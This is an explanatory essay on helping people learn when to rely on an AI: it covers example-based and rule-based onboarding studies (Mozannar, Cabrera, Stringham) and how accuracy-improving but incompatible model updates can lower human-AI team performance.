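The theory draws on research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. The CAJA player described earlier seemed to learn this way at first, but she ended up following one general rule, which the learner assumed by the theory never does.

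### Choosing the examples

The algorithm needs a set of cases for which the developer knows the right answer, the AI's answer and how likely the user is to be right. It tries to minimize the learner's wrong final decisions on this set. At each step, it tests every remaining case with every possible limit on how far the lesson extends, and keeps the combination that prevents the most wrong decisions. In the strict version, a lesson may extend only to cases with the same best choice as the example.

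Suppose a classifier fails on younger patients and a doctor errs on older ones, but she believes the opposite. She therefore accepts the classifier's advice on younger patients, overrides it on older ones, and gets all six of the patients below wrong. In this example, similarity means closeness in age.

| Age | Classifier | Doctor alone | Best choice | Patients one lesson can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
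| 20 | wrong | right | override | 4 |
| 30 | wrong | right | override | 4 |
| 41 | wrong | right | override | 3 |
| 52 | wrong | right | override | 1 |
| 60 | right | wrong | accept | 1 |
| 70 | right | wrong | accept | 2 |

The 52-year-old makes a poor example because the 60-year-old, only eight years older, needs the opposite choice. A lesson from the 52-year-old therefore can't extend the 11 years needed to cover the 41-year-old. A lesson from the 30-year-old can extend 22 years and cover all four patients on whom the classifier fails. The algorithm picks that case first, though the 20-year-old would do equally well. This cuts the doctor's errors from six to two. The algorithm then picks the 70-year-old with a limit of ten years, which eliminates the remaining errors. For a new patient aged 45, the doctor applies the first lesson and overrides the classifier. A patient aged 56 is outside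 both limits, so the doctor follows her old habit.

A greedy method like this never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss the best set of examples. Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much this costs. If L is the number of wrong decisions after teaching, then

L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(best) + (1/e) L(none),

where e is about 2.718 and "best" is the best possible set of the same size. The chosen examples therefore achieve at least 63% of the possible improvement. If a user makes 100 wrong decisions without teaching, and the best nine examples would leave 20, the algorithm's nine leave at most 49. The proof requires the strict version and a learner who behaves exactly as assumed. It also covers only the cases from which the algorithm chose, not the new ones that the user will meet at work.

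Choosing examples carefully matters most when there are few of them. One simulation paired an AI that was about 90% accurate with a learner who recognized six of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed on the others. Four examples chosen by the algorithm raised the accuracy of the final decisions from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four examples that were typical of the images raised it to 94.6%. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%.

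The algorithm also needs detailed information about the learner. In another simulation, the learner relied on the AI too often and was 16.7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible policy. Thirty examples cut this gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had full information about the learner, to 6.9 points when it lacked data on how the learner tended to use the AI, and only to 13.5 points when it lacked data on where the learner would err without the AI. Developers can collect this information in advance. For a follow-up paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues recorded how people did the task alone and how they used the AI without training.

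Other theorists have dropped the assumption of a flawless learner. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) considers a student who sometimes misjudges whether an example fits a rule. The student might, for instance, have a 10% chance of mistaking 27 for a prime. The teacher looks for examples that will probably leave the student with an approximately correct rule.

### A test with crowdworkers

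Mozannar and colleagues turned each selected case into a lesson with four steps.

1. The user answers the question herself or lets the AI answer.
2. She sees the right answer, the AI's answer and the choice she should have made.
3. She sees two contrasting cases that show where the lesson stops applying, along with words typical of the region. For the 30-year-old patient, the contrasting cases would be the 52-year-old, who is just inside the limit, and the 60-year-old, who is just outside.
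4. She writes a rule that describes the region and says what to do there.

They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. They found only a few small regions of error in one of the best models of the time, so they simulated an AI instead. It was always right on some of 11 topics, such as plants, movies and soccer, and always wrong on the others. Fifty people studied nine examples, each from a different topic, and then answered 15 new questions without feedback. Participants could read their own rules during the test, but they couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

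Another 50 people studied 18 examples chosen with LIME, a method that finds the words that most influence a model's answer. They solved nine with feedback, wrote down lessons, and then read the other nine. A third group of 50 received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer.

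| Group | All questions | Answered themselves | Let the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by the new method | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| – the 25 with accurate rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| – the 25 without | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| Taught with LIME | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Overall, people taught by the new method did about as well as people with no teaching. This comparison is hard to interpret because the untaught group had extra help. They could check the AI's answer against the text, or press the button when it matched an answer they had already found. The taught group did significantly better than either of the other groups on the questions people answered themselves.

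The researchers read the participants' rules without knowing their test scores. Twenty-five of the 50 had identified the intended topics, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02). Of the rest, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Participants with accurate rules scored 9 points higher overall than those without (p = 0.01).

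Participants who learned the AI's weak spots scored 9 points higher, but learning them may not have caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign who would learn the rules. Most of the difference comes from questions that participants answered themselves. Participants with accurate rules also worked faster, at about 32 seconds per question compared with 41. Some of them may have been better readers who would have scored higher without any training.

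The last column of the table supports this doubt. The AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions, so someone who let it answer at random would score about 47 on those answers, while someone who let it answer only where an accurate rule indicated it was reliable would score 100. Participants with accurate rules scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7 points, so they barely used the rules to decide when to rely on the AI, even though the rules were on the screen.

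The payoffs may explain part of this. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, and a wrong answer from the AI cost them no more than one of their own. Someone who found a question too hard therefore lost nothing by letting the AI try, even on a topic where they expected it to fail. A similar test with CAJA's payoffs, which penalize accepting a wrong answer, would show more clearly whether people act on what they have learned.

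### Learning about the AI or practicing the task

Teaching examples also give people practice at the task, which can raise their scores even if they learn nothing about the AI. This risk is greater with crowdworkers, whose skill is less stable than an expert's. The LIME group is a partial control, because its members also solved nine questions with feedback. They did no better than people with no teaching on the test questions they answered themselves (56.9 against 57.6), so practice alone probably doesn't explain the new method's advantage on those questions. The comparison can't show which part of the method helped, because the two groups saw different examples and only one saw contrasting cases.

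In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach participants the task itself, which was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple model from before the chatbot era could do this with 86% accuracy, and the researchers wanted people to learn the patterns it used. For example, the word "Chicago" suggests a fake, because people who invent a visit tend to name the city instead of specific places.

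In the first experiment, 480 people worked without help from the model, 80 in each of six groups. One group had no training. The others read guidelines, studied ten examples, or did both. In each example, they judged a review and then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had influenced it most. Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every trained group did better than the untrained one, but the difference was statistically significant only for guidelines and for examples picked at random. Two algorithms that chose examples to cover the most important words did no better than random choice.

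That result doesn't refute the case for selecting examples to teach an AI's errors, because the model happened to be right on every tutorial example and participants had no chance to learn where it fails. But it shows that choosing examples by a sensible mathematical criterion may make no difference to real learners. Learners' opinions of the training are also an unreliable measure of whether it works. About 90% of those given both guidelines and examples found the training useful, a larger share than in the group given random examples, but they were no more accurate.

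A second experiment with another 480 people added help during the test. After the same tutorial, people who saw the telltale words in each review highlighted, in one color for genuine and another for fake, were more than 70% accurate. Also showing them the model's answer did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Forgetting

Lai and colleagues had also watched 16 students use the tutorials. All four who received only the guidelines said there were too many to remember, and seven of the 12 who saw selected examples simply memorized words or matched patterns. One selection algorithm repeated important words in examples at least three apart to counter forgetting. This brought no benefit, but people took the test right after the tutorial. Spaced repetition is known mainly for helping people remember over longer periods, so the experiment was not a good test of it.

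Mozannar and colleagues kept participants' rules on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them and the study can't show how long the lessons last. Retention matters because a doctor may not see the kind of patient the AI often gets wrong until weeks after her training.

Correcting mistakes may help people remember what they learn. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people to predict how simulated robots choose a route, for instance when a shorter path crosses mud. Participants corrected false demonstrations of a robot's behavior and explained their reasoning, which seemed to improve their retention. Earlier studies found a similar benefit when schoolchildren corrected wrong answers in mathematics. Narayan's participants were learning what a robot does, however, not when to distrust it. Those who worked out the rewards and penalties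 behind the robot's choices made the best predictions, another sign that good learners look for rules and don't just recall the nearest example.

### Computed and perceived similarity

The most serious weakness of the method is that a person may not see the similarity that the algorithm measures. For text, the algorithm compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to passages so that related passages get similar numbers, but people may compare cases in other ways. Suppose that the 30-year-old and the 60-year-old in the earlier example have diabetes and the other four patients don't. A doctor who studies the two correctly selected cases, the patients aged 30 and 70, might conclude that she should override the classifier for patients with diabetes and accept its advice for everyone else. She would then get four of the six patients wrong.

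Some participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study made this kind of mistake. After seeing an example meant to teach that the AI was bad at questions about movies, one wrote that it was bad at comparing release dates. This happened even though the researchers had made the regions easier to recognize than usual by computing 25 groups and keeping 11 with distinct themes. When they grouped questions using the real model's embeddings, one group had far more errors than average but no theme they could identify, so an example from it would teach users nothing they could apply.

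Written lessons can have the same problem. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people descriptions of where GPT-3.5, an older language model, tends to fail. On machine learning questions, the participants' accuracy at predicting its failures fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

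The simulations mostly don't test what happens when a learner compares cases by the wrong features. Mozannar and colleagues did add random errors to the limit of each lesson, which widened the gap to the best policy from 6.4 to 9.7 points, but those errors represent a learner who applies a lesson too broadly or too narrowly.

The contrasting cases and typical words are meant to show users which kind of similarity matters, but half of the users still missed it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead learn the similarity measure from people's judgments, so that the algorithm groups cases as users do. This would make the lessons easier to apply, but only if the AI's errors also fall into groups that people recognize. In the follow-up paper, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had a language model describe each region instead of asking users to do it.

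## Teaching users with rules and descriptions of AI behavior

A user who studies an example has to guess which other cases the lesson applies to. A written rule can make this explicit, as in "The classifier is often wrong about patients under 40." To write such a rule, a developer has to find a group of cases on which the AI does unusually well or badly and describe the group in words the user can apply to a new case.

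### Finding a group and describing it

If every case has labels, such as a patient's age and diagnosis, a developer can compute the AI's accuracy for each label. Photographs and free text often lack such labels. For these, researchers have built slice discovery algorithms, which look for sets of similar cases with a high error rate. A person then looks through each set and describes what the cases have in common.

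*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions are true. The researchers showed 15 people sets of photographs and asked them to describe where an object detection model did badly. Some sets came from two leading algorithms, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then found photographs that matched each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them. People identified real weaknesses more often when they saw the algorithms' sets. However, descriptions that fit more of the photographs in a set were not significantly more likely to be correct, and people often disagreed about how to describe the same set.

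A description can fit every photograph in a set and still be wrong about where a model errs. Suppose a model misses 150 of 1,000 stop signs, including 15 of the 100 photographed in snow. If a slice discovery algorithm groups those 15, anyone would describe the group as "snow", yet the model misses 15% of signs in snow and 15% of the rest. The algorithm left out the 85 snowy photographs in which the model found the sign. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, which developers should test on every case that fits the description.

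Even a true description may not be worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues judge each group by two numbers:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A rule with low coverage leaves most errors undetected, and a rule with a low error ratio makes users distrust many correct answers. The necessary error ratio depends on the stakes. CAJA's 80% threshold for accepting an answer corresponds to an error ratio of 0.25. Stringham and colleagues use 0.5, so the AI is wrong on at least a third of the group.

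A description can also be too broad or too narrow. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the skill that each test question requires, then arranges the skills in a tree from broad to specific. It reports a weakness only if the model does badly on that skill and on all its larger subdivisions. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic operations, *EvalTree* should warn about abstract algebra, not algebra in general. Such differences can be large. On one collection of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was right 75.1% of the time when it had to count combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% when it had to analyze geometric relationships with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues propose measures of whether a description matches the model's errors and helps developers improve the model, but users may still be unable to apply a description that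 does well on these measures.

Asking an AI to describe its own weaknesses can't replace testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found across nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behavior mostly fit AI assistants in general.

### Behavior descriptions

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposed showing such findings to users. A behavior description states how an AI performs on a group of cases, for example, "our system incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time". It differs from an explanation, which tries to tell the user why the AI gave a particular answer. A good description should help the user decide what to do, be short enough to remember, and concern a common or serious failure. People start to ignore warnings if a system shows too many.

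Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing one failure in a machine learning model often causes others, and that the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find. Until developers can fix a failure, describing it lets people work with the imperfect model.

They tested this with 225 online workers, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions: working alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its behavior. Each participant classified 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 in one group where it was weak and 1 of 5 in another. Participants were told that it was 90% accurate overall. Those who received descriptions saw one about the AI's accuracy whenever a case belonged to a weak group.

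| Task | The AI's weak groups | Accuracy with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | higher than people alone, lower than the AI alone |
| Classify satellite images | clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | no significant difference from the other conditions |
| Identify birds | two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | higher than people alone and the AI alone |

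The gains over people working alone were significant for reviews (p < 0.001) and barely significant for birds (p = 0.048). But on both tasks, people who saw the AI's answers with descriptions did not differ significantly overall from people who saw the answers without them, so part of each gain may have come from the AI's advice rather than the descriptions. On satellite images, people were about 90% accurate alone and corrected many of the AI's mistakes without being warned.

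Descriptions could help by leading users to catch the AI's failures. The best evidence comes from woodpeckers, one of six groups of cases on which the AI was weak. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, and the descriptions prevented that loss. The descriptions showed no significant benefit in any of the other five groups.

Descriptions could also lead people to rely more on the AI where it is strong. On the ordinary reviews, the AI's answers alone raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and answers with descriptions raised it by about 21. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors are confined to groups that users know about. This is plausible, but the seven-point difference is too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size, and participants with descriptions didn't say they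 trusted the AI more.

Participants in the review task also left useful information unused. Each review had only two possible answers, so reversing the AI's answer whenever a description appeared would have made a participant right on 26 of 30 reviews, compared with 22 for always accepting the AI's answer. In all three conditions, participants averaged fewer than 22. Cabrera and colleagues think participants may not have known whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Participants did improve with practice, and those with descriptions gained about 0.6 percentage points per review, or 18 points over the whole task.

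The researchers used a mock-up AI in this experiment and planned its errors, so the descriptions were guaranteed to be accurate. A developer with a real AI must find out where it fails before describing its errors to users.

### Rules learned from people's decisions

Mozannar and colleagues automated that discovery in their follow-up to the work on exemplars. Like the exemplar method, their algorithm, IntegrAI, looks for cases where people should change how they use the AI. If people already ignore the AI's bad advice on a group of cases, a rule about that group doesn't help.

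The algorithm works as follows.

1. Researchers record people's answers without the AI, and how often they use the AI when nobody has trained them.
2. A model converts every case into an embedding e. For photographs they use CLIP, which gives similar lists of numbers to images and text with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm searches for a region with a center c and a radius γ. A case belongs to it if ‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ, where the weights w determine how much each number in the embedding counts. (The full version also takes the AI's answer into account.)
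4. It chooses the region and the advice, "use the AI" or "ignore it", that would prevent the most errors. The region must not be too large or too small, and most cases in it should call for the same advice.
5. It adds that rule to the user's presumed habits and searches for the next region.

A language model then describes each region from 15 cases inside it and five outside it. Next, the algorithm finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, shows both to the model, and asks it to revise the description. In one example, the region contained highways at night without cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of cars. The algorithm found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

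The lessons resemble those in the exemplar study, but users read a description of each region instead of writing one. They also see how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and at the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photographs. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw recommendations during the test, which repeated the relevant rule whenever a case fell in one of the regions.

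| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| – after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| – with recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| – after training, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Training significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), and people also answered faster. The written rules are unlikely to have been the main reason. One described its region as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph in the test. Practice may have helped more, or the lessons may have encouraged people to use the AI. People pressed the button to adopt its answer for 25.5% of photographs with training, compared with 16.5% without it. Another group practiced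 on examples from a different algorithm, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance.

Training made no difference on the exam questions. But everyone, trained or not, had first seen a card listing GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, including 43% on machine learning and 86% on psychology and sociology, so the untrained group already knew much of what the lessons taught. The result suggests that lessons add little to a short table, though users may still benefit from knowing where an AI fails. Another reason, according to Mozannar and colleagues, is that GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which already alerted people to some errors.

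Recommendations without training seemed to lower people's scores on the exam questions by about five points, and people took six seconds longer per question. This may be because they had to consider advice about the AI as well as its answer and explanation. The drop in scores isn't statistically significant after correction (p = 0.101), and neither is the four-point gain from recommendations on traffic lights (p = 0.206). On both tasks, trained people scored slightly lower with recommendations than without, so the experiments give no good reason to show recommendations.

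### Why teaching fails

The training may have failed on the exam questions because GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern that anyone could describe, because the algorithm missed the pattern, or because people learned the rules but didn't act on them. Stringham and colleagues ran separate tests to distinguish these explanations.

To check for patterns, they grouped questions by the test collections' existing labels. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in all five mathematics subjects and in two health subjects, which together accounted for 36.7% of its health errors. So patterns did exist, but a rule like "don't use GPT-3.5 for mathematics" avoids every mathematical error only by excluding all mathematics questions, including any it would answer correctly.

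The patterns were less useful for a stronger model. In MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labeled by the skill they test, five groups passed the threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one group passed, and it accounted for 11.2%. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a user knows one rule that covers 11.2% of its errors, with an error ratio of 0.5. At CAJA's payoffs, the rule would add about 9 cents per 100 cases to her earnings, compared with 160 cents for full knowledge of the error boundary. A GPT-4o user can therefore learn little from these labels alone, though other ways of grouping the problems might reveal patterns they miss.

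Better evidence that the algorithm missed patterns comes from a test in which Stringham and colleagues gave four methods the AI's wrong answers and checked whether they could recover the known groups. Another language model scored the best match for each group from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its scores agreed closely with a person's. For the mathematics subjects in MMLU, asking GPT-4o what the wrong answers had in common scored 4.5, and IntegrAI scored 2.4. For abstract algebra, GPT-4o's description included field extensions and cyclic groups, while IntegrAI's referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving". IntegrAI never scored above 3.25 for any model or subject area.

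This comparison is somewhat unfair to IntegrAI, which normally looks for mistakes in how people use the AI. The score also doesn't penalize a method for adding false descriptions. But the rules from the original experiment support the same conclusion. GPT-3.5's three weakest subjects on the card were global facts, machine learning and moral scenarios, with accuracies of 42% to 44%. The published list of 11 descriptions includes global statistics but not machine learning or moral scenarios.

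To test whether people learned the rules, Stringham and colleagues taught the same descriptions to 20 participants, who predicted when GPT-3.5 would fail but did not answer the questions themselves. Eighteen predicted better after the training than before (p = 0.0009). With the 14 subjects weighted equally, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. The evidence is limited because there was no untrained group and participants saw the same 20 questions twice. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after only two of six crowdworkers in a pilot seemed to understand the task.

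People can therefore learn something from such descriptions, and may even act on it, without it showing up in the accuracy of their final decisions. For example, someone may correctly decide not to use the AI and then get the question wrong herself. Suppose there are 14 equally common subjects, and a user recognizes GPT-3.5's three weakest, answers those questions alone and gets half of them right. She would be only about 1.5 percentage points more accurate overall than if she had accepted every AI answer. The original experiment could not reliably detect a gain that small.

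The hotel reviews provide clearer evidence that people don't act on what they know, because the description was on the screen and reversing the AI's answer required no skill. The earlier exemplar study also suggests this, since participants who wrote accurate rules still let the AI answer many questions on topics it got wrong. But no participants in these studies both predicted the AI's failures and made decisions with its help on the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the exam result is due to people not using the rules and how much is due to rules that couldn't have helped them.

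### Remembering, over-applying and replacing rules

Users have to remember each rule they are taught. The traffic light training had ten regions and the exam training had seven, and participants in each were tested soon afterwards. Cabrera and colleagues avoided the problem by displaying each description when it was relevant. This is easy for a group like "reviews under 50 words", because software can count words, but harder when membership depends on something the AI itself tends to misjudge.

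Users also apply rules to cases the rules don't cover, as Stringham and colleagues' participants did with machine learning questions. The researchers included questions that matched none of the descriptions, and participants recognized this only 63% of the time. Participants had also learned that GPT-3.5 was good at sociology, and many apparently assumed this included moral scenarios. Before the training, they predicted it would fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw. Afterwards, they predicted only three failures, and their accuracy on these questions fell from 64% to 12%.

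Users can also extend a warning too far. After learning that GPT-3.5 was weak at mathematics, participants became more pessimistic about statistics questions that it got right. Under CAJA's payoffs, wrongly distrusting the AI loses less than wrongly relying on it, so developers should be more careful about how far users might extend "you can rely on the AI here" than about how far they might extend a warning.

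Rules can also become outdated when the model changes. Only one MathCAMPS group passed the threshold for GPT-4o, so at least four of the five warnings for GPT-3.5 would no longer apply to a user who switched. Those warnings would mostly waste the user's time, but an old assurance that the model is reliable could mislead them, as the imaginary doctor's old belief about elderly patients did.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis for each new model and releasing updated descriptions with it. A developer can update descriptions of accuracy by testing the new model on the same labeled cases. IntegrAI also requires data on how people use the AI, and records from the old model may not show how they will use the new one.

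## How a more accurate update can lower team performance

An update can suddenly invalidate what users have learned, from experience or from a lesson, about where an AI fails. According to *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), developers usually update a classifier by collecting more data, training a new version and releasing it if it performs better than the old one. That comparison shows whether the new version makes fewer errors, but not whether it makes them on the same cases.

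Suppose Marvin gets every blue square wrong and everything else right. Blue squares make up 20 of every 100 objects in a CAJA game. A player who has learned this computes the answer for blue squares and accepts Marvin's answer for everything else. Then an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Marvin now gets every blue square right but every small red circle wrong, and these make up 15 of every 100 objects. The player doesn't know this and carries on as before.

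| Objects, per 100 | Earnings before the update | After it, with old beliefs | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blue squares | 0 | 0 | 80 cents |
| 15 small red circles | 60 cents | −240 cents | 0 |
| 65 others | 260 cents | 260 cents | 260 cents |
| Total | 320 cents | 20 cents | 340 cents |

She now accepts 15 wrong answers and needlessly computes 20 objects that Marvin has right. Once she learns the new error boundary, she will earn 20 cents more per 100 rounds than she did before the update. But every 100 rounds she plays with outdated beliefs cost her 300 cents, and she needs 1,500 later rounds to earn that back. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from an experiment.

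A player who had never looked for a pattern and simply accepted everything would gain from the same update, because her earnings would rise from zero to 100 cents. One rule covers both players. If a player doesn't change which objects she accepts, the update changes her earnings by

20 × (errors fixed − errors added) cents,

counting only the objects she accepts. For the player who accepts everything, the update fixes 20 errors and adds 15. For the player who knew the old boundary exactly, it fixes none and adds 15. A player who had caught only half of Marvin's errors on blue squares would fall from 160 cents to 60. So in this example, the players with the most accurate beliefs lose the most.

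The player will probably discover the new errors before the new successes, because her score drops when she accepts a wrong answer but doesn't change when she computes an object that Marvin gets right. If she learns to compute small red circles and keeps computing blue squares too, she earns 260 cents per 100 rounds, which is 60 cents less than before the update, and she may never find out why.

### Locally and globally compatible updates

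In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with the updated system. Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, with the user's beliefs in place of the older programs. Let h₁ be the old version and h₂ the new one. Let m(x) mean that the user trusts the AI on case x, and let A(x, u) mean that u is the right action for that case. The update is locally compatible with her mental model if, for every case x,

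[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

In words, wherever she trusted the AI and the old version was right, the new version is also right. The update is globally compatible if, for every case x,

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

Global compatibility requires the new version to be right on every case that the old version got right, regardless of who the user is. Those cases include all the ones on which a particular user trusted the AI and it was right, so a globally compatible update is locally compatible with any mental model.

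A locally compatible update isn't always globally compatible. The imaginary doctor accepts her classifier's advice on elderly patients and reviews every younger one. Suppose a new version is still right about all the elderly patients and corrects the 50 old errors on younger ones, but makes 20 new errors on younger patients the old version got right. This update is locally compatible with her beliefs, since she reviews those 20 patients anyway. It isn't globally compatible, and a colleague who had learned to trust the classifier on those 20 patients would now accept 20 wrong answers. The two conditions are the same for a user who trusts the AI on everything, while every update is locally compatible for a user who trusts it on nothing.

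Individual users need local compatibility, but a developer with many users may be unable to learn what each one believes or give each a different version. Bansal and colleagues therefore propose global compatibility instead. They also define a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, because few updates will achieve full global compatibility.

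Both conditions concern only new errors, so a compatible update doesn't guarantee that the user benefits. Suppose that after the update Marvin errs only on small blue squares, which make up 15 of every 100 objects, and now gets the five large ones right. The player still earns 320 cents if she keeps her old rule, and 340 if she discovers that Marvin is now right about large blue squares.

A globally compatible version is at least as accurate as the old one on the same cases, but a locally compatible version can be less accurate because it could get much worse on cases where the user never trusts the AI.

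### The update experiment

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues tested whether an incompatible update hurts real players' performance. Each game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The researchers divided the players into three groups.

| Group | Marvin's errors after the update |
|---|---|
| Same boundary | follow the same two-condition rule as before |
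| Compatible boundary | follow a three-condition rule inside the old one, such as "small blue squares" after "blue squares" |
| Incompatible boundary | follow a three-condition rule that includes objects Marvin used to get right |

Scores rose as players learned the original boundary, then leveled off. After the incompatible update, players had to learn a new boundary, and scores fell below the level the researchers expected without an update. Scores then leveled off again. The compatible update raised team performance.

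The most informative comparison is between the compatible and incompatible groups. Both played with a Marvin that was 85% accurate and followed a three-condition rule, so neither accuracy nor the number of conditions explains why one group did better. The group with the same boundary is harder to compare with the others because its rule still had two conditions, and Bansal and colleagues found in *Beyond Accuracy* that players scored higher when a rule had more conditions. It's also unclear how Marvin became more accurate in that group. If Marvin errs on every blue square, accuracy can rise only if blue squares become rarer or Marvin starts to get some of them right, and the paper doesn't specify which happened.

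The evidence that the incompatible update was worse than no update is weaker. The researchers took the no-update scores from another experiment and extended them to round 150, assuming that players had stopped improving by round 75. If players would have kept improving, the no-update scores should be higher, which means the incompatible update did more harm than the graph shows and the compatible one did less good. If players would have grown tired and careless, the opposite is true.

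The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers present it as a graph without test statistics, and Bansal adds none in the dissertation, which reprints the study. The groups were probably about as small as in the other CAJA experiments, and the researchers again dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants. In the incompatible group, this probably removed people who tried to relearn the boundary and failed, which would make the harm look smaller than it was. The researchers also don't report how many of the errors after the incompatible update were new, so we can't compare the fall in scores with the fall expected from the payoffs.

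The game was also too short to show whether the update would eventually help players. In the example with small red circles, a player who relies on outdated beliefs earns 3 cents less per round than before the update, and after relearning she earns only 0.2 cents more than before it. With 75 rounds left, she ends up worse off if relearning takes five rounds or more. Some loss was therefore almost certain if the new errors resembled those in the example and players had learned the old boundary. The experiment mainly shows that people form such beliefs and rely on them long enough for an update to hurt them. It can't show how an update would affect a doctor who uses the new version for years.

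CAJA players also have no expertise to help them notice when an answer is wrong. A doctor might notice that a prediction about an elderly patient makes no sense and override it, which would reduce the harm from an update. But slow feedback and the doctor's own mistakes would increase that harm. Bansal suggests real-world studies that combine people's own problem-solving with the trust they have learned to place in an AI.

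There appears to be no published replication of the experiment and no study that directly contradicts it. A proper test has to let people learn where one version fails before switching them to another. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied a real update to a face recognition model and predicted that people would do better with the more accurate version. However, their online experiment picked one of the two versions at random for each of only eight trials, so participants had little chance to learn the weaknesses of either. The claim that an incompatible update can hurt a team therefore has strong support from arithmetic but little from experiments.

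### What the size of the loss depends on

The arithmetic does show when the loss will be large. Take a user who knew the old boundary exactly. Out of every 100 cases, let n be the number that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and let d be the reduction in the total number of errors. As before, accepting a right answer gains G and accepting a wrong one loses L. Each round on outdated beliefs then takes

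(1 + L/G) × n/d

later rounds to repay. In CAJA, L is four times G. The update in the example has n = 15 and d = 5, which gives 15 rounds.

The table shows what happens if Marvin still makes 15 errors after the update but some of them are on objects that the old version also got wrong.

| New errors, of 15 | Earnings per 100 rounds with old beliefs | Later rounds needed to repay 100 |
|---|---|---|
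| 0 | 320 cents | 0 |
| 1 | 300 cents | 100 |
| 3 | 260 cents | 300 |
| 12 | 80 cents | 1,200 |
| 15 | 20 cents | 1,500 |

If the two versions' errors are unrelated, the expected number of new errors is twelve, because Marvin used to get 80% of all objects right. A developer who leaves the overlap to chance therefore gets a result close to the worst case. A large improvement in accuracy shortens the recovery. If Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 99% and the one remaining error were new, the team would need only about 26 rounds to make up for 100 rounds played on outdated beliefs.

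Higher stakes lengthen the time needed to make up the losses from an update. In the original example, where a wrong answer loses 16 cents, it takes 1,500 rounds to make up the losses from 100 rounds. It would take 600 rounds if a wrong answer lost 4 cents, and 30,300 if it lost 400 cents. But people may also check more when a mistake would be very costly, and a user who checks every answer doesn't act on outdated trust.

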